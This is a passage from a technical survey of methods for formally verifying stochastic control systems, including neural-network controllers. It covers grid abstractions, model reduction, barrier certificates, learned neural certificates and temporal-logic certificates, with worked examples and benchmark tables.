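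The bound also assumes that the algorithm has no information about the system except its smoothness. Engineers usually know much more about a building. They have formulas for the heat flow, they know that each room exchanges heat mainly with its neighbours, and the requirement may concern only a few of the temperatures. Methods that scale better than a plain grid rely on such facts and stop working when the facts don't hold.

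### Reducing the number of cells

An adaptive grid, such as the non-uniform one that FAUST² can build, helps when only a small region needs fine cells. But with ten rooms, even if only half of each room's band needs fine cells, the fine region still contains 8 × 10²⁸ cells. If the density is equally steep everywhere, the adaptive grid becomes uniform and saves no cells.

Model reduction removes variables before gridding. The toolbox SySCoRe replaced the seven-variable building model with a two-variable one and divided that into 9 million cells. It found a controller with a guaranteed success probability of up to 0.973 in 71 seconds. The guarantee carries over to the full building because the tool bounds how far the two models can drift apart. In the four-variable version of the benchmark, it used a drift limit of 0.1 °C and calculated a 0.0054 probability of exceeding it at each step. It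 then narrowed the band and deducted the probability, as in the one-room case.

This works for the building because the requirement concerns the temperature in one zone, and two variables are enough to predict that temperature closely. If all seven variables mattered equally, either the permitted drift would have to grow until it used up the 0.5 °C margin, or the deduction would become too large. Longer requirements also take longer to check. As the automaton that counts the steps grew from 8 to 12 locations, the run time on the seven-variable building rose from 71 to 777 seconds and the best probability fell to 0.954. Nonlinearity can increase run time more than dimension does. SySCoRe took 53 minutes on a nonlinear oscillator with only two variables, 45 times the 71 seconds it took on the seven-variable building, whose dynamics are linear.

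### Analysing one room at a time

Compositional methods divide the building into rooms, analyse each room separately and combine the results. In the simplest version, the analysis of one room allows its neighbours to have any temperature in the comfort band. Ten rooms then need ten grids of 1,550 cells, or 15,500 cells in total.

Analysing a room separately, while allowing for every temperature its neighbours might have, is more conservative when the rooms affect each other strongly. Suppose a room gains 0.005 °C per step for every degree by which a neighbour is warmer, using the coefficient from the competition's continuous-time room model. Two neighbours anywhere between 19 and 23 °C can then shift the room's next temperature over a range of 0.04 °C, which is small compared with noise of 0.5 °C. With a coefficient of 0.2, as between rooms joined by an open door, the range is 1.6 °C. An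 analysis that allows for the whole range may find no controller that works, even though the neighbours would not be at their worst temperatures all the time.

The chance that at least one room fails also grows with the number of rooms. If the noise in different rooms is independent and each room stays in its band with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them do so is about 0.90 for ten rooms but only about 0.05 for 300. A 90 per cent guarantee for 300 rooms requires each room to fail less than once in about 2,800 runs. Even a perfect analysis would give these figures, because keeping every room comfortable is harder in a large building.

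*Small-gain conditions* check whether disturbances can build up as they pass from room to room. A room's gain is how far its temperature shifts when its neighbours' temperatures deviate by one degree. In the heated room on its low setting, a permanent deviation of 1 °C in both neighbours shifts the temperature by about 0.08 °C with the weak coupling and 0.77 °C with the strong one. If the product of the gains around every loop of rooms is below 1, deviations die out, however many rooms there are. If the product reaches 1 around any loop, the method gives no guarantee, although the building may still be safe.

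*Dissipativity conditions* add up the subsystems' influences on one another instead of bounding each one. *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems* (Anand, Lavaei and Zamani, 2021) uses them with barrier certificates, which are functions of the state that prove safety without a grid. Each subsystem gets its own function, whose expected value may rise at each step by no more than a given *supply*. The supply is a quadratic expression in the subsystem's output and the influence it receives from the others. If the supplies add up to zero or less for every state of the network, the sum of the functions is a certificate for the whole network.

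If the supply is influence times output, and two subsystems with outputs y₁ and y₂ receive y₂ and −y₁ respectively, the total supply is y₂y₁ − y₁y₂ = 0, however large the outputs are. Anand and colleagues point out that the condition may place no limit on the number of subsystems or on their gains when connections are antisymmetric in this way, whereas a small-gain condition would still limit the gains. Heat flow between rooms is also favourable. If the influence on a room is the sum of its temperature differences with its neighbours, the supplies add up to minus the sum of the squared differences, which is never positive. This makes room networks an easy test for the method. A network in which subsystems amplify each other's deviations could fail the condition.

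Anand and colleagues apply the method to a circular building with 300 rooms. Earlier methods involved finding the individual functions first, then checking whether they fitted together, and starting again if they did not. Their algorithm searches for the functions and the combined condition at the same time, splitting the search into one small problem per subsystem.

The controllers in that building are local, but a single neural network that reads all 300 temperatures and sets all 300 heaters would connect every room to every other, even if the walls were perfectly insulated. The analysis would have to bound how much each temperature can change each heater setting. If those effects were large, splitting the building into rooms would help little.

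### Making transitions cheaper

Parallel tools spread the work over many processors and need no special structure in the system, but the work still grows just as fast with the number of rooms. Each added room, if divided into 1,550 cells, multiplies the total number of cells by 1,550 and the number of cell pairs by 2.4 million. After a few more rooms, no realistic number of processors would be enough.

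IMPaCT builds interval MDPs in parallel on CPUs and GPUs. For a vehicle model with three state variables, 7,938 cells and 30 inputs, it took about 52 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing transition probabilities. AMYTISS, another parallel tool, can save a great deal of memory by computing each probability when value iteration uses it instead of storing it, but it then has to repeat the computation at every time step.

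Factored models store fewer numbers by using independence. If the noise in each room is independent of the noise in the others, the probability of landing in a ten-dimensional cell is the product of ten one-room probabilities. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds interval MDPs this way. With κ cells per axis, n variables and |A| actions, an ordinary interval MDP stores 2κ²ⁿ|A| numbers, while the factored one stores 2nκⁿ⁺¹|A|. Smaller boxes also cause less trouble because the method checks one axis at a time whether a box fits inside a cell.

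Factoring cuts the storage for the ten-room building by a factor of 5 × 10²⁷, but still leaves about 2 × 10³⁶ numbers for each joint heater setting, because the model keeps every cell as a starting point.

The largest test was a robot moving in a plane, with four state variables and 810,000 cells. The formulas predict that factoring cuts memory by a factor of 6,750, but the measured factor was 24, from 80 gigabytes to 3.4. Both programs left out transitions with zero probability, so the ordinary model was much smaller than the formula suggests. It still did not fit in the test computer's 18 gigabytes. The factored version guaranteed that the robot would reach its goal with probability at least 0.868. The method treats the dynamics as unknown and estimates the probabilities from samples, so this guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence. It used 25,000 samples for each pair of cell and action,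 about 180 billion in total, which is practical only in simulation.

Factoring allows strong coupling, since a room's average next temperature may depend on every other room, as long as the noise is independent. In a real building, weather breaks this assumption because one gust of cold air cools many rooms at once. Nazeri and colleagues prove that wider intervals cannot fix this. If the probabilities of landing in the cells are not products of one-variable probabilities, no factored model of this form is sound on that grid. Changing the coordinates sometimes restores independence.

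IntervalMDP.jl used a closely related factored model in the competition. An ordinary interval MDP for the seven-variable building would have taken about 3 petabytes, whereas the tool needed 781 megabytes. Factoring made the calculation possible, but the grid was still too coarse for a useful guarantee.

### Keeping related cells together

The multi-interval and set-valued MDPs of Gracia and Lahijanian reduce the looseness of the intervals by using groups of cells. To find the groups, the method divides the noise into regions of known probability and computes, for each region, the set of states the system could reach from a given cell. The two-variable example has five equally likely regions, and none of the five reachable sets fits inside a single cell, so the interval MDP gives every cell a lower limit of zero. A set-valued MDP keeps the probability of each set however many cells it overlaps,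 which matters more as the dimension grows.

This approach doesn't require independent noise or weak coupling, so it can be used when rooms share the same weather. But the reachable sets must be small compared with the whole state space. If the system amplifies small differences so strongly that one cell can lead almost anywhere, each group contains nearly every cell, and the calculation has to use the worst case among them. Even when the reachable sets are small, the number of cells stays the same. Multi-interval MDPs also require solving a linear optimisation problem for each cell and action at every step.

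### How far the tools have got

The *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* described tools for stochastic models as at an early stage compared with tools for models without probabilities. The stochastic category did not run in 2024. Six tools took part in 2025, and the organisers added simplified benchmarks because grid-based tools often have difficulty with many variables. One of these benchmarks models a vehicle with three state variables instead of seven.

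| Method and tool | System | State variables | Cells | Run time | Guaranteed probability or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored interval MDP, IntervalMDP.jl | building | 4 | 1,225 | under 1 s | at most 0.08; mean gap between bounds 0.25 |
| Factored interval MDP, IntervalMDP.jl | building | 7 | 4.9 million | 2 h 12 min | below 10⁻¹⁰; gap above 0.9999 |
| Model reduction, SySCoRe | building | 4, reduced to 2 | 4 million | 40 s | up to 0.973 |
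| Model reduction, SySCoRe | building | 7, reduced to 2 | 9 million | 71 s | up to 0.973 |
| Parallel interval MDP, IMPaCT | vehicle | 3 | 7,938 | 52 min | not reported |
| Parallel MDP, AMYTISS | vehicle | 3 | not reported | 5.6 min | about 0.99; error not reported |
| Factored interval MDP from data, Nazeri and colleagues | unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 17 min, construction only | 0.922 |
| Factored interval MDP from data, Nazeri and colleagues | planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 2 h 17 min, construction only | 0.868 |

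None of these results gives a useful guarantee from a grid over more than four variables. SySCoRe's result for seven variables comes from a grid over two variables. All the tools in the table construct their own controllers, so none of the figures includes the work of bounding a neural network's output in each cell.

The rows are not directly comparable, partly because the tools ran on different computers. Abate and colleagues also note that implementations of the seven-variable building use different equations, some with a control input and some without. In the four-variable case, SySCoRe had to control the temperature in one zone, while IntervalMDP.jl had to control it in two. For the patrol robot, AMYTISS gave a maximum probability of 0.81 of reaching the target while avoiding the obstacle, whereas IntervalMDP.jl guaranteed at least 0.9998 on average. AMYTISS handles only bounded time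 horizons and the benchmark has no time limit, so the two tools were probably solving different problems.

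## A pendulum pushed at random: barrier certificates and learned certificates

Within their three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker could check only six steps of a pole-balancing neural network. A barrier certificate, which can cover an unlimited number of steps, is a function that gives every state a number. The number is low wherever the system may start, is high wherever the system is unsafe, and does not tend to rise from one step to the next. These properties are enough for a proof, and checking them requires looking only one step ahead.

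### A barrier that no run can cross

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 for hybrid systems without probabilities. In discrete time, such a certificate is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- B(next state) ≤ B(x) for every state x and every possible disturbance.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

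An example is a system whose single state variable halves at every step, x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k). It starts within 0.1 of zero and is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more from zero. The function B(x) = x² − 0.5 is a certificate because it is at most −0.49 at the start, is at least 0.5 in the unsafe states, and never increases, since each step divides x² by four.

If a disturbance of up to 0.4 in either direction is added, the system can jump from 0 to 0.4, which raises x² and breaks the third condition. Safety still follows from a weaker condition, that any step starting with B ≤ 0 also ends with B ≤ 0. The function B(x) = x² − 0.64 meets this condition because a state within 0.8 of zero moves to a state within 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8 of zero. The system therefore stays safe forever.

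Normally distributed noise can push the system past 1 from any state in a single step, so no barrier of this kind exists. A certificate can then only bound the probability of failure.

### Certificates for random motion

Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas extended the idea to stochastic systems. As Xue (2026) notes in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, they built on an inequality for random processes named after Jean Ville. The version for a limited number of steps uses two constants, γ and c, and has four conditions:

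- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≤ γ for every initial state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x;
- the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(x) + c, for every safe state x.

Together they imply

P( the system becomes unsafe within N steps ) ≤ γ + cN

To see why, we can imagine a very large number of runs, each frozen as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of B over all the runs starts at γ or less. Each step raises it by at most c, since frozen runs no longer change, so after N steps the average is at most γ + cN. B is at least 1 on every failed run and at least 0 on every other run, so the fraction of runs that failed is at most this average, and therefore at most γ + cN.

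If c = 0, B is a *supermartingale*, meaning its expected next value is never above its present value. The bound is then γ for every N, so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most γ. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 euro, cannot borrow, and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding 10 euros.

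### One system, five certificates

Add normal noise to the one-variable system:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + w(k), where w has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1

As before, the system starts within 0.1 of zero and is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more. The simplest candidate is B(x) = x². It is at most 0.01 at the start, so γ = 0.01, and at least 1 in the unsafe states. Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, which exceeds x² by at most 0.01, so c = 0.01. Over ten steps, the probability of failure is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11.

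Another candidate is B(x) = exp(20(x² − 1)), which is also at least 1 in the unsafe states. At the start it is at most e^(−19.8), or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. For normal noise w with mean zero and variance σ², the expected value of exp(a(m + w)²) is exp(am²/(1 − 2aσ²)) / √(1 − 2aσ²), provided that 2aσ² is below 1. With a = 20, σ² = 0.01 and m = 0.5x, the expected next value of B is 1.29 exp(8.33x² − 20). The expected rise per step is largest at x = 0, at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding ten times this rise to the starting value gives a ten-step bound of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹.

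| Function | γ | c | Bound over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| x⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | 0.0037 |
| x⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| exp(20(x² − 1)) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| exp(30(x² − 1)) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

All five bounds are correct for the same system, whose true probability of failure is below 10⁻¹⁶. An engineer who tried only x² might conclude that the controller is too dangerous to use.

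The functions differ in their values at the states in between. The upper bound on the probability of failure from x is B(x) plus a contribution from c. At x = 0.5, the function x² gives 0.25, although the probability of failure from there within ten steps is below 10⁻¹³. The function exp(20(x² − 1)) gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is much closer. But a function can be too steep. With 50 or more in place of 20, the expected next value is infinite, so there is no bound.

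The difference grows with the horizon. With x², the bound reaches 1 after 99 steps and is useless from then on. With exp(20(x² − 1)), it is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ after 36,000 steps, or an hour at ten steps a second.

No function can give a useful bound with c = 0 here, because the noise eventually pushes the system past 1 with probability one. If the noise shrinks along with the state, c = 0 is possible. For example, for x(k+1) = (0.5 + w(k)) x(k), the expected next value of x² is 0.26x², so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 0.01. c = 0 is also possible if the run ends when the system reaches a target, as in a reach-avoid requirement.

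### Searching with sums of squares

If B is a polynomial, a computer can search for it using the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) shows how to use this fact when a condition has to hold only on the part of the state space where h(x) ≥ 0. A polynomial p is non-negative there if p = s₀ + s₁h, where s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares.

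For B(x) = x² in the example above, the proofs are one line each:

- Initial states satisfy 0.01 − x² ≥ 0, and γ − B(x) is equal to 0.01 − x².
- Unsafe states satisfy x² − 1 ≥ 0, and B(x) − 1 is equal to x² − 1.
- B(x) + c minus the expected next value of B is 0.75x², which is a square.

In a real search, the coefficients of B and of the squares are all unknown. A polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as zᵀQz, where z lists every product of the state variables up to degree d and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding such matrices is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation problem. The solver finds B and the proof that it is valid at the same time.

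This method needs no grid, and for a fixed degree the computation grows much more slowly with dimension than it does with a grid. For a polynomial of degree 8, Q has 15 rows with two state variables and 1,001 with ten. But the last condition contains B evaluated at the next state, so cubic dynamics raise the degree from 8 to 24, and with ten variables Q then has 646,646 rows. As the table shows, a low degree can give a bound millions of times weaker than a better function would.

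A neural network of on-off units is not a polynomial, so the closed loop is not one either. An engineer first has to enclose the network between polynomials, and the resulting bounds hold for every controller inside that enclosure.

The search sometimes fails because of the certificate's shape. Mazouz and colleagues use a separate polynomial for each number of steps remaining, which works like value iteration without dividing the state space into cells. Each polynomial should lie below the true probability of success. Where it cannot do so exactly, the optimiser adds slack. The final guarantee is the lowest value of the last polynomial on the initial states minus the accumulated slack. Their method can also search for a polynomial controller together with the certificate.

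A system may be safe even when a solver finds no certificate for it. Xue proves that for certain systems this happens only because the polynomial degree is too low. The theorem covers reach-avoid requirements in continuous time, for polynomial systems with noise in every direction and sets with smooth boundaries. If the true probability of success is strictly above the required one from every initial state, a sum-of-squares search of high enough degree will find a polynomial certificate. That degree may be far too high for a computer to handle.

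### A neural network as the certificate

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks for both the policy and the certificate. One of its test systems is again an inverted pendulum. Its state is the angle from upright and the angular velocity, and random noise disturbs both at every step. The pole starts within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 0.3 radians per second. The policy has to bring both numbers within 0.2 of zero. A state is unsafe if the pole leans by 0.6 to 0.7 radians and is not moving back towards upright.

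Their certificate is a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. To prove a success probability of p, it must be a function V with these properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state;
- outside the target, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

For p = 0.9, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 10 before the pole can become unsafe. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most 0.1. The run must end, either at the target or at a state where V has reached 10, because V cannot keep falling by ε on average without becoming negative. This takes at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average from the initial state x₀. The run therefore ends at the target with probability at least 0.9.

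This guarantee has no time limit, whereas finite abstraction usually accumulates error with every step. But like any "safe until target" requirement, it no longer applies once the pole reaches the target. Later researchers designed certificates for tasks that continue beyond a single target.

Žikelić and colleagues first train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They then find V with a loop of two programs, a *learner* and a *verifier*. The learner trains a second network to satisfy the conditions at a finite collection of states, and the verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise the verifier returns counterexamples, states where it found a violation, and the learner adds them to its collection and trains again. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

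The learner can use random samples and approximate averages without making the proof unsound, because soundness depends only on the verifier. A badly trained certificate can delay verification, but it cannot cause the verifier to accept an unsafe policy.

Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each attempt was limited to three hours. The highest probabilities Žikelić and colleagues proved were 93.3 per cent for a system with linear dynamics and a bounded control input, 92.1 per cent for the pendulum, and 90.4 per cent for a vehicle avoiding two obstacles. They also tried a simpler approach, which first finds a function proving that the system reaches the target and then derives a safety bound from it. This approach proved a probability of only 47.9 per cent for the pendulum.

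In all the successful cases, the learner could also change the policy. A further experiment started from policies with much less training. The learner failed on all three systems when it could train only the certificate. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7 per cent for the first system and 80.9 per cent for the vehicle, but still failed on the pendulum. These failures do not show that the original policies were unsafe, but a company that wanted to certify a policy it had already tested would have to accept a changed one and test it again.

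### How checking the certificate brings the grid back

The verifier cannot evaluate the last condition at every state, so it checks the condition with a margin at each point of a mesh. Suppose every state lies within distance τ of a mesh point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each variable. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly the certificate, the dynamics and the policy can change.

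Moving from a mesh point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ, and the value of V there by at most L_V L_f (1 + L_π) τ. Adding the two changes in V gives τK, where

K = L_V ( L_f (1 + L_π) + 1 )

If the expected fall in V at a mesh point is greater than τK, V also falls on average at every state nearby.

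The number of mesh points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, d. For the corners of a cubic cell to lie within τ of its centre, the cell can be at most 2τ/d wide. The pendulum's state space is 1.4 wide in each direction, so covering it with τ = 0.001 takes about 2 million cells. A space of the same width would take 9 billion cells with three variables and 60 trillion with four. The verifier also divides the noise into cells to bound the expected value of V, so extra noise variables add further computation.

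This still takes less computation than finite abstraction on the same grid. The verifier calculates one expected value for each cell, while an abstraction needs a probability for each pair of cells, or about 4 trillion probabilities for the pendulum. The verifier can also use small cells only where the margin is narrow.

A higher probability p requires a finer mesh. V must rise from at most 1 in the initial states to 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones, and in the pendulum example these sets are 0.3 apart. L_V is therefore at least 30 for p = 0.9 and at least about 3.3 million for p = 0.999999. Since V is at most 1 in the initial states and never negative, it cannot fall by more than 1 from there. τK must therefore be below 1, which for p = 0.999999 requires τ to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Covering just the initial states outside the target would then take more than 2 trillion cells.

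### Logarithmic certificates

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this steepness by training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. This logarithm is at most 0 in the initial states and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) in the unsafe ones. For p = 0.999999, it has to reach 13.8 instead of a million, and the smallest possible Lipschitz constant for the pendulum falls from 3.3 million to 46.

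The expected-decrease condition becomes

ln( expected value of exp V(next state) ) ≤ V(x) − ε

so exp V is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, and the guarantee is the same. The advantage comes from the way errors enter the check. A change of τK in V multiplies exp V by at most e^(τK). Where exp V is small, the possible error is small too, whereas the ordinary check uses the steepest slope anywhere in the state space. In one calculation for p = 0.9999, the logarithmic check allowed a mesh more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

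The one-variable example shows the same effect. Its good certificate, exp(20(x² − 1)), grows by more than eight orders of magnitude from the initial states to the unsafe states, but its logarithm is a simple parabola that rises by less than 20.

Badings and colleagues also improve the estimate of the Lipschitz constants. The usual estimate multiplies together the greatest possible amplification in each layer of the network, as if one input could trigger all of them at once. Their method accounts for how much each unit's output affects the next layer. For a small example network, it reduced the estimate from 10 to 4.

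With both changes, they proved 99.9999 per cent for the pendulum in an average of 137 seconds. Their version of the older method needed 721 seconds to prove 80 per cent, and could not reliably prove 90 per cent within half an hour. Both methods ran on the same computer, so almost all of the improvement came from the choice of certificate and the quality of the bounds.

Results for larger systems were less consistent. For a chain of three integrators, a linear system with three state variables, the method proved 99.9999 per cent in about 7.6 minutes. For a planar robot, also with three variables, it proved 99.99 per cent but failed at 99.9999. In a preliminary test with four variables, it proved up to 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts. As in the earlier work, the learner could change the policy.

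### Putting the proof into the training

In the learner–verifier loop, the learner may spend a long time on a certificate that satisfies the conditions at its sample states but is hard to verify. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification step. The method divides the state space into cells and computes guaranteed bounds on the certificate and its expected rate of change in each cell. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations over all the cells, so when it reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the network is a valid certificate.

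During training, the program regularly splits the cells that violate the conditions most and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy them by a wide margin. For a pendulum with a fixed, previously trained controller, it needed 9,227 cells to prove a success probability of 95 per cent. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues used 49,306 cells for the same result, but was about three times faster.

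Kong and colleagues measured the effect of dimension using a family of linear systems with noise that depends on the state. Variables can be added to these systems without changing the structure of their equations. Proving 95 per cent took 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and almost 32 hours with five. The number of cells rose from 607 to 342,208.

The method can also train a controller and its certificate together. One test used a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The controller has to take it from near-hover to forward flight. Although the model has only three state variables, training took nearly 23 hours, about 128 times as long as for the linear system with three variables. The aircraft's aerodynamics are much more complicated, and the program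 had to find a controller as well as a certificate.

| Method | System | State variables | Policy | Proved probability | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | changed during search | 0.921 | up to 3 h |
| Badings and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | changed during search | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Badings and colleagues | three integrators | 3 | changed during search | 0.999999 | 7.6 min |
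| Badings and colleagues | planar robot | 3 | changed during search | 0.9999 | 6.7 min |
| Badings and colleagues | preliminary test | 4 | changed during search | 0.9999 in half the attempts | up to 90 min |
| Kong and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | fixed | 0.95 | 7 min |
| Kong and colleagues | tilt-rotor | 3 | trained with certificate | 0.95 | 22.8 h |
| Kong and colleagues | linear system | 5 | fixed | 0.95 | 31.7 h |

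Kong and colleagues set a target of 95 per cent in advance, so their figures are not the highest probabilities the method could prove. Their systems also run in continuous time, while the other systems move in discrete steps, and the studies used different computers.

For larger systems, they replace the cells with up to a million randomly sampled states and require the certificate's conditions to hold at each one. They adjust only the last layer of the network, which turns the task into a linear program. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables. A system with ten variables took 94 seconds.

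However, the guarantee is much weaker. For the ten-variable system, the conditions hold on all but 0.013 per cent of the state space, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. The bound on the probability of success follows only if they also hold in the remaining part, which can be wide in ten dimensions despite its small volume. A cube with 0.013 per cent of the volume of the state space has sides 41 per cent as long. If such a region lay between the starting states and the target, most runs might pass through it.

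### Certificates as a test for network verifiers

If a system has no random noise, and its dynamics, policy and certificate are all networks of on-off units, an engineer can also check the certificate by joining the three into one network. The certificate's conditions then become conditions on the joined network's outputs, which general-purpose network verifiers can check. These verifiers split the problem into cases, by input range or by the on-off state of individual units, and need no fixed mesh.

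*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks of this kind from the yearly competition for such tools. The first, *cersyve*, uses common control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to prove that every state the certificate classifies as safe meets the safety constraint, and that the system can never leave this set of states. The proof must cover the whole bounded state space, whereas many other benchmarks in the competition concern only small changes to one image. The 2026 edition used 12 networks with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters each, and allowed an average of about a minute and a half per network.

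The second benchmark, *LSNC-ReLU*, concerns stability and uses a *Lyapunov function*, which decreases along every run and so shows that the system settles down. The controlled system is a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. Each of the 80 questions covers a ring-shaped region where the Lyapunov function lies between two values, and a tool has less than half a minute on average to answer each question.

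Six variables is more than any system in the table above has, but these questions are easier because there is no random noise, so the verifier has no expected values to bound, and because the networks are very small, with 275 parameters in LSNC-ReLU. That benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because the original equations contain sines and cosines. A proof of stability therefore applies to the imitating network. To extend it to the original equations, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the two and show that the Lyapunov function still decreases when that difference is included.

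## A patrolling robot: certificates for temporal logic tasks

The pendulum's certificates covered one trip to a target, and their guarantee ended on arrival. A hospital robot that patrols without end needs a different guarantee. It must return to its charger again and again and never enter the stairwell. In temporal logic:

**always eventually** charger **and always not** stairwell

"Always eventually" means that at every moment another visit to the charger still lies ahead, so the robot must visit it infinitely often.

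A barrier certificate can handle the stairwell half of the formula, because any violation occurs at a particular step, in a particular state. The charger half has no such unsafe state. However long the robot has been away from the charger, it may still come back, so no finite part of a run can violate the requirement. A robot that parks in a corner forever violates it without ever entering an unsafe state.

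An engineer could add a deadline, such as a return within 100 steps, by treating the number of steps since the last visit as an extra state variable and a count of 101 as unsafe. This task is stricter than returning infinitely often. Suppose the robot reaches the charger with probability one half at every step. It then returns infinitely often with probability one, but over unlimited time it also misses the deadline with probability one, because each trip has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of taking more than 100 steps.

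### Splitting a violation into steps

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) extends ordinary barrier certificates to formulas that use only "always" and "next" and apply to a fixed number of steps. This class includes the stairwell requirement but not the endless charging.

Suppose the robot also must not carry water from the kitchen onto a carpet: **always** ( kitchen **implies always not** carpet ). The method has four stages:

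1. Negate the formula and build an automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces that violate it. Here it moves from "dry" to "wet" in the kitchen, and from "wet" to "failed" on the carpet.
2. List every path through the automaton that ends in "failed", ignoring the time spent waiting in one location.
3. Cut each path into reachability steps, here "from the start to the kitchen" and "from the kitchen to the carpet". For each step, find a barrier certificate that bounds its probability.
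4. Multiply the bounds along each path, add the products over all paths, and subtract the total from 1.

If the two steps have bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, the probability of a violation is at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the robot satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.98. The bound of 0.2 holds from every state in the kitchen, however the robot got there, so the bounds can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent.

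Adding the stairwell to the formula creates another path, directly from the start to the stairwell. If that path's bound is 0.01 and the 0.2 bound also covers reaching the stairwell from the kitchen, the total rises to 0.03.

The main case study has two state variables, normally distributed noise and three regions, called P, Q and R here. A run that starts in P must avoid Q throughout or avoid R throughout, and a run that starts in R must avoid Q. For traces of length five, Jagtap and colleagues report these bounds:

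| Violating path | Step bounds | Product |
|---|---|---|
| R, then Q | 0.00586 | 0.00586 |
| P, then Q, then R | 0.00232 and 0.00449 | 0.00001 |
| P, then R, then Q | 0.00391 and 0.00488 | 0.00002 |

The total is 0.00589, which gives a lower bound of 0.99411 on the probability of success. The computation took 29 minutes.

However, this bound cannot hold for every starting state. In Jagtap and colleagues' definitions, R and Q share an edge, and a run that starts in R next to that edge can have almost a 50% chance of crossing into Q at the first step. On the edge itself, the barrier function would have to be both at most 0.00586 and at least 1. The theorem behind the method is still valid, but when the starting region touches the target region, a continuous barrier function can give only the trivial bound of 1.

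A second case study covers a building with ten rooms, far too many for a grid. If all the rooms start between 18 and 19.75 °C, they must never all be between 20.25 and 22 °C at once. Likewise, if they all start in the higher range, they must never all be in the lower one at once. Jagtap and colleagues report a probability of at least 0.982 that the building meets this requirement, using two quadratic certificates found in 18 minutes. They state a horizon of 50, but their calculation covers only 9 transitions.

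This result also fails a simple check. When all ten rooms have the same temperature, the certificate is a nonnegative quadratic function of that temperature. If it is at most 0.018 at both 18 and 19.75 °C, it is at most 0.045 at 20.25 °C, where it must be at least 1. A quadratic certificate could not prove even 0.6 here. Numerical solvers round numbers, so engineers need to check a solver's certificate exactly before treating it as a proof.

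Even with correct certificates, multiplying the bounds can give a loose result, because the method allows each step almost the whole time span, although the steps on a path have to share it. Suppose each step has the same small chance c of happening at any moment. The probability of completing k steps in order within T moments is then roughly (cT)ᵏ/k!, but the method gives (cT)ᵏ, which is 24 times too high for a path with four steps. If the solver finds no certificate for a step, the method uses 1 as its bound. If this happens for every step on a path, the guarantee becomes trivial.

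### Certificates for tasks that never end

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, present a certificate for *omega-regular* properties. These are the properties of infinite traces that a finite automaton can recognise, and they include every property expressible in LTL.

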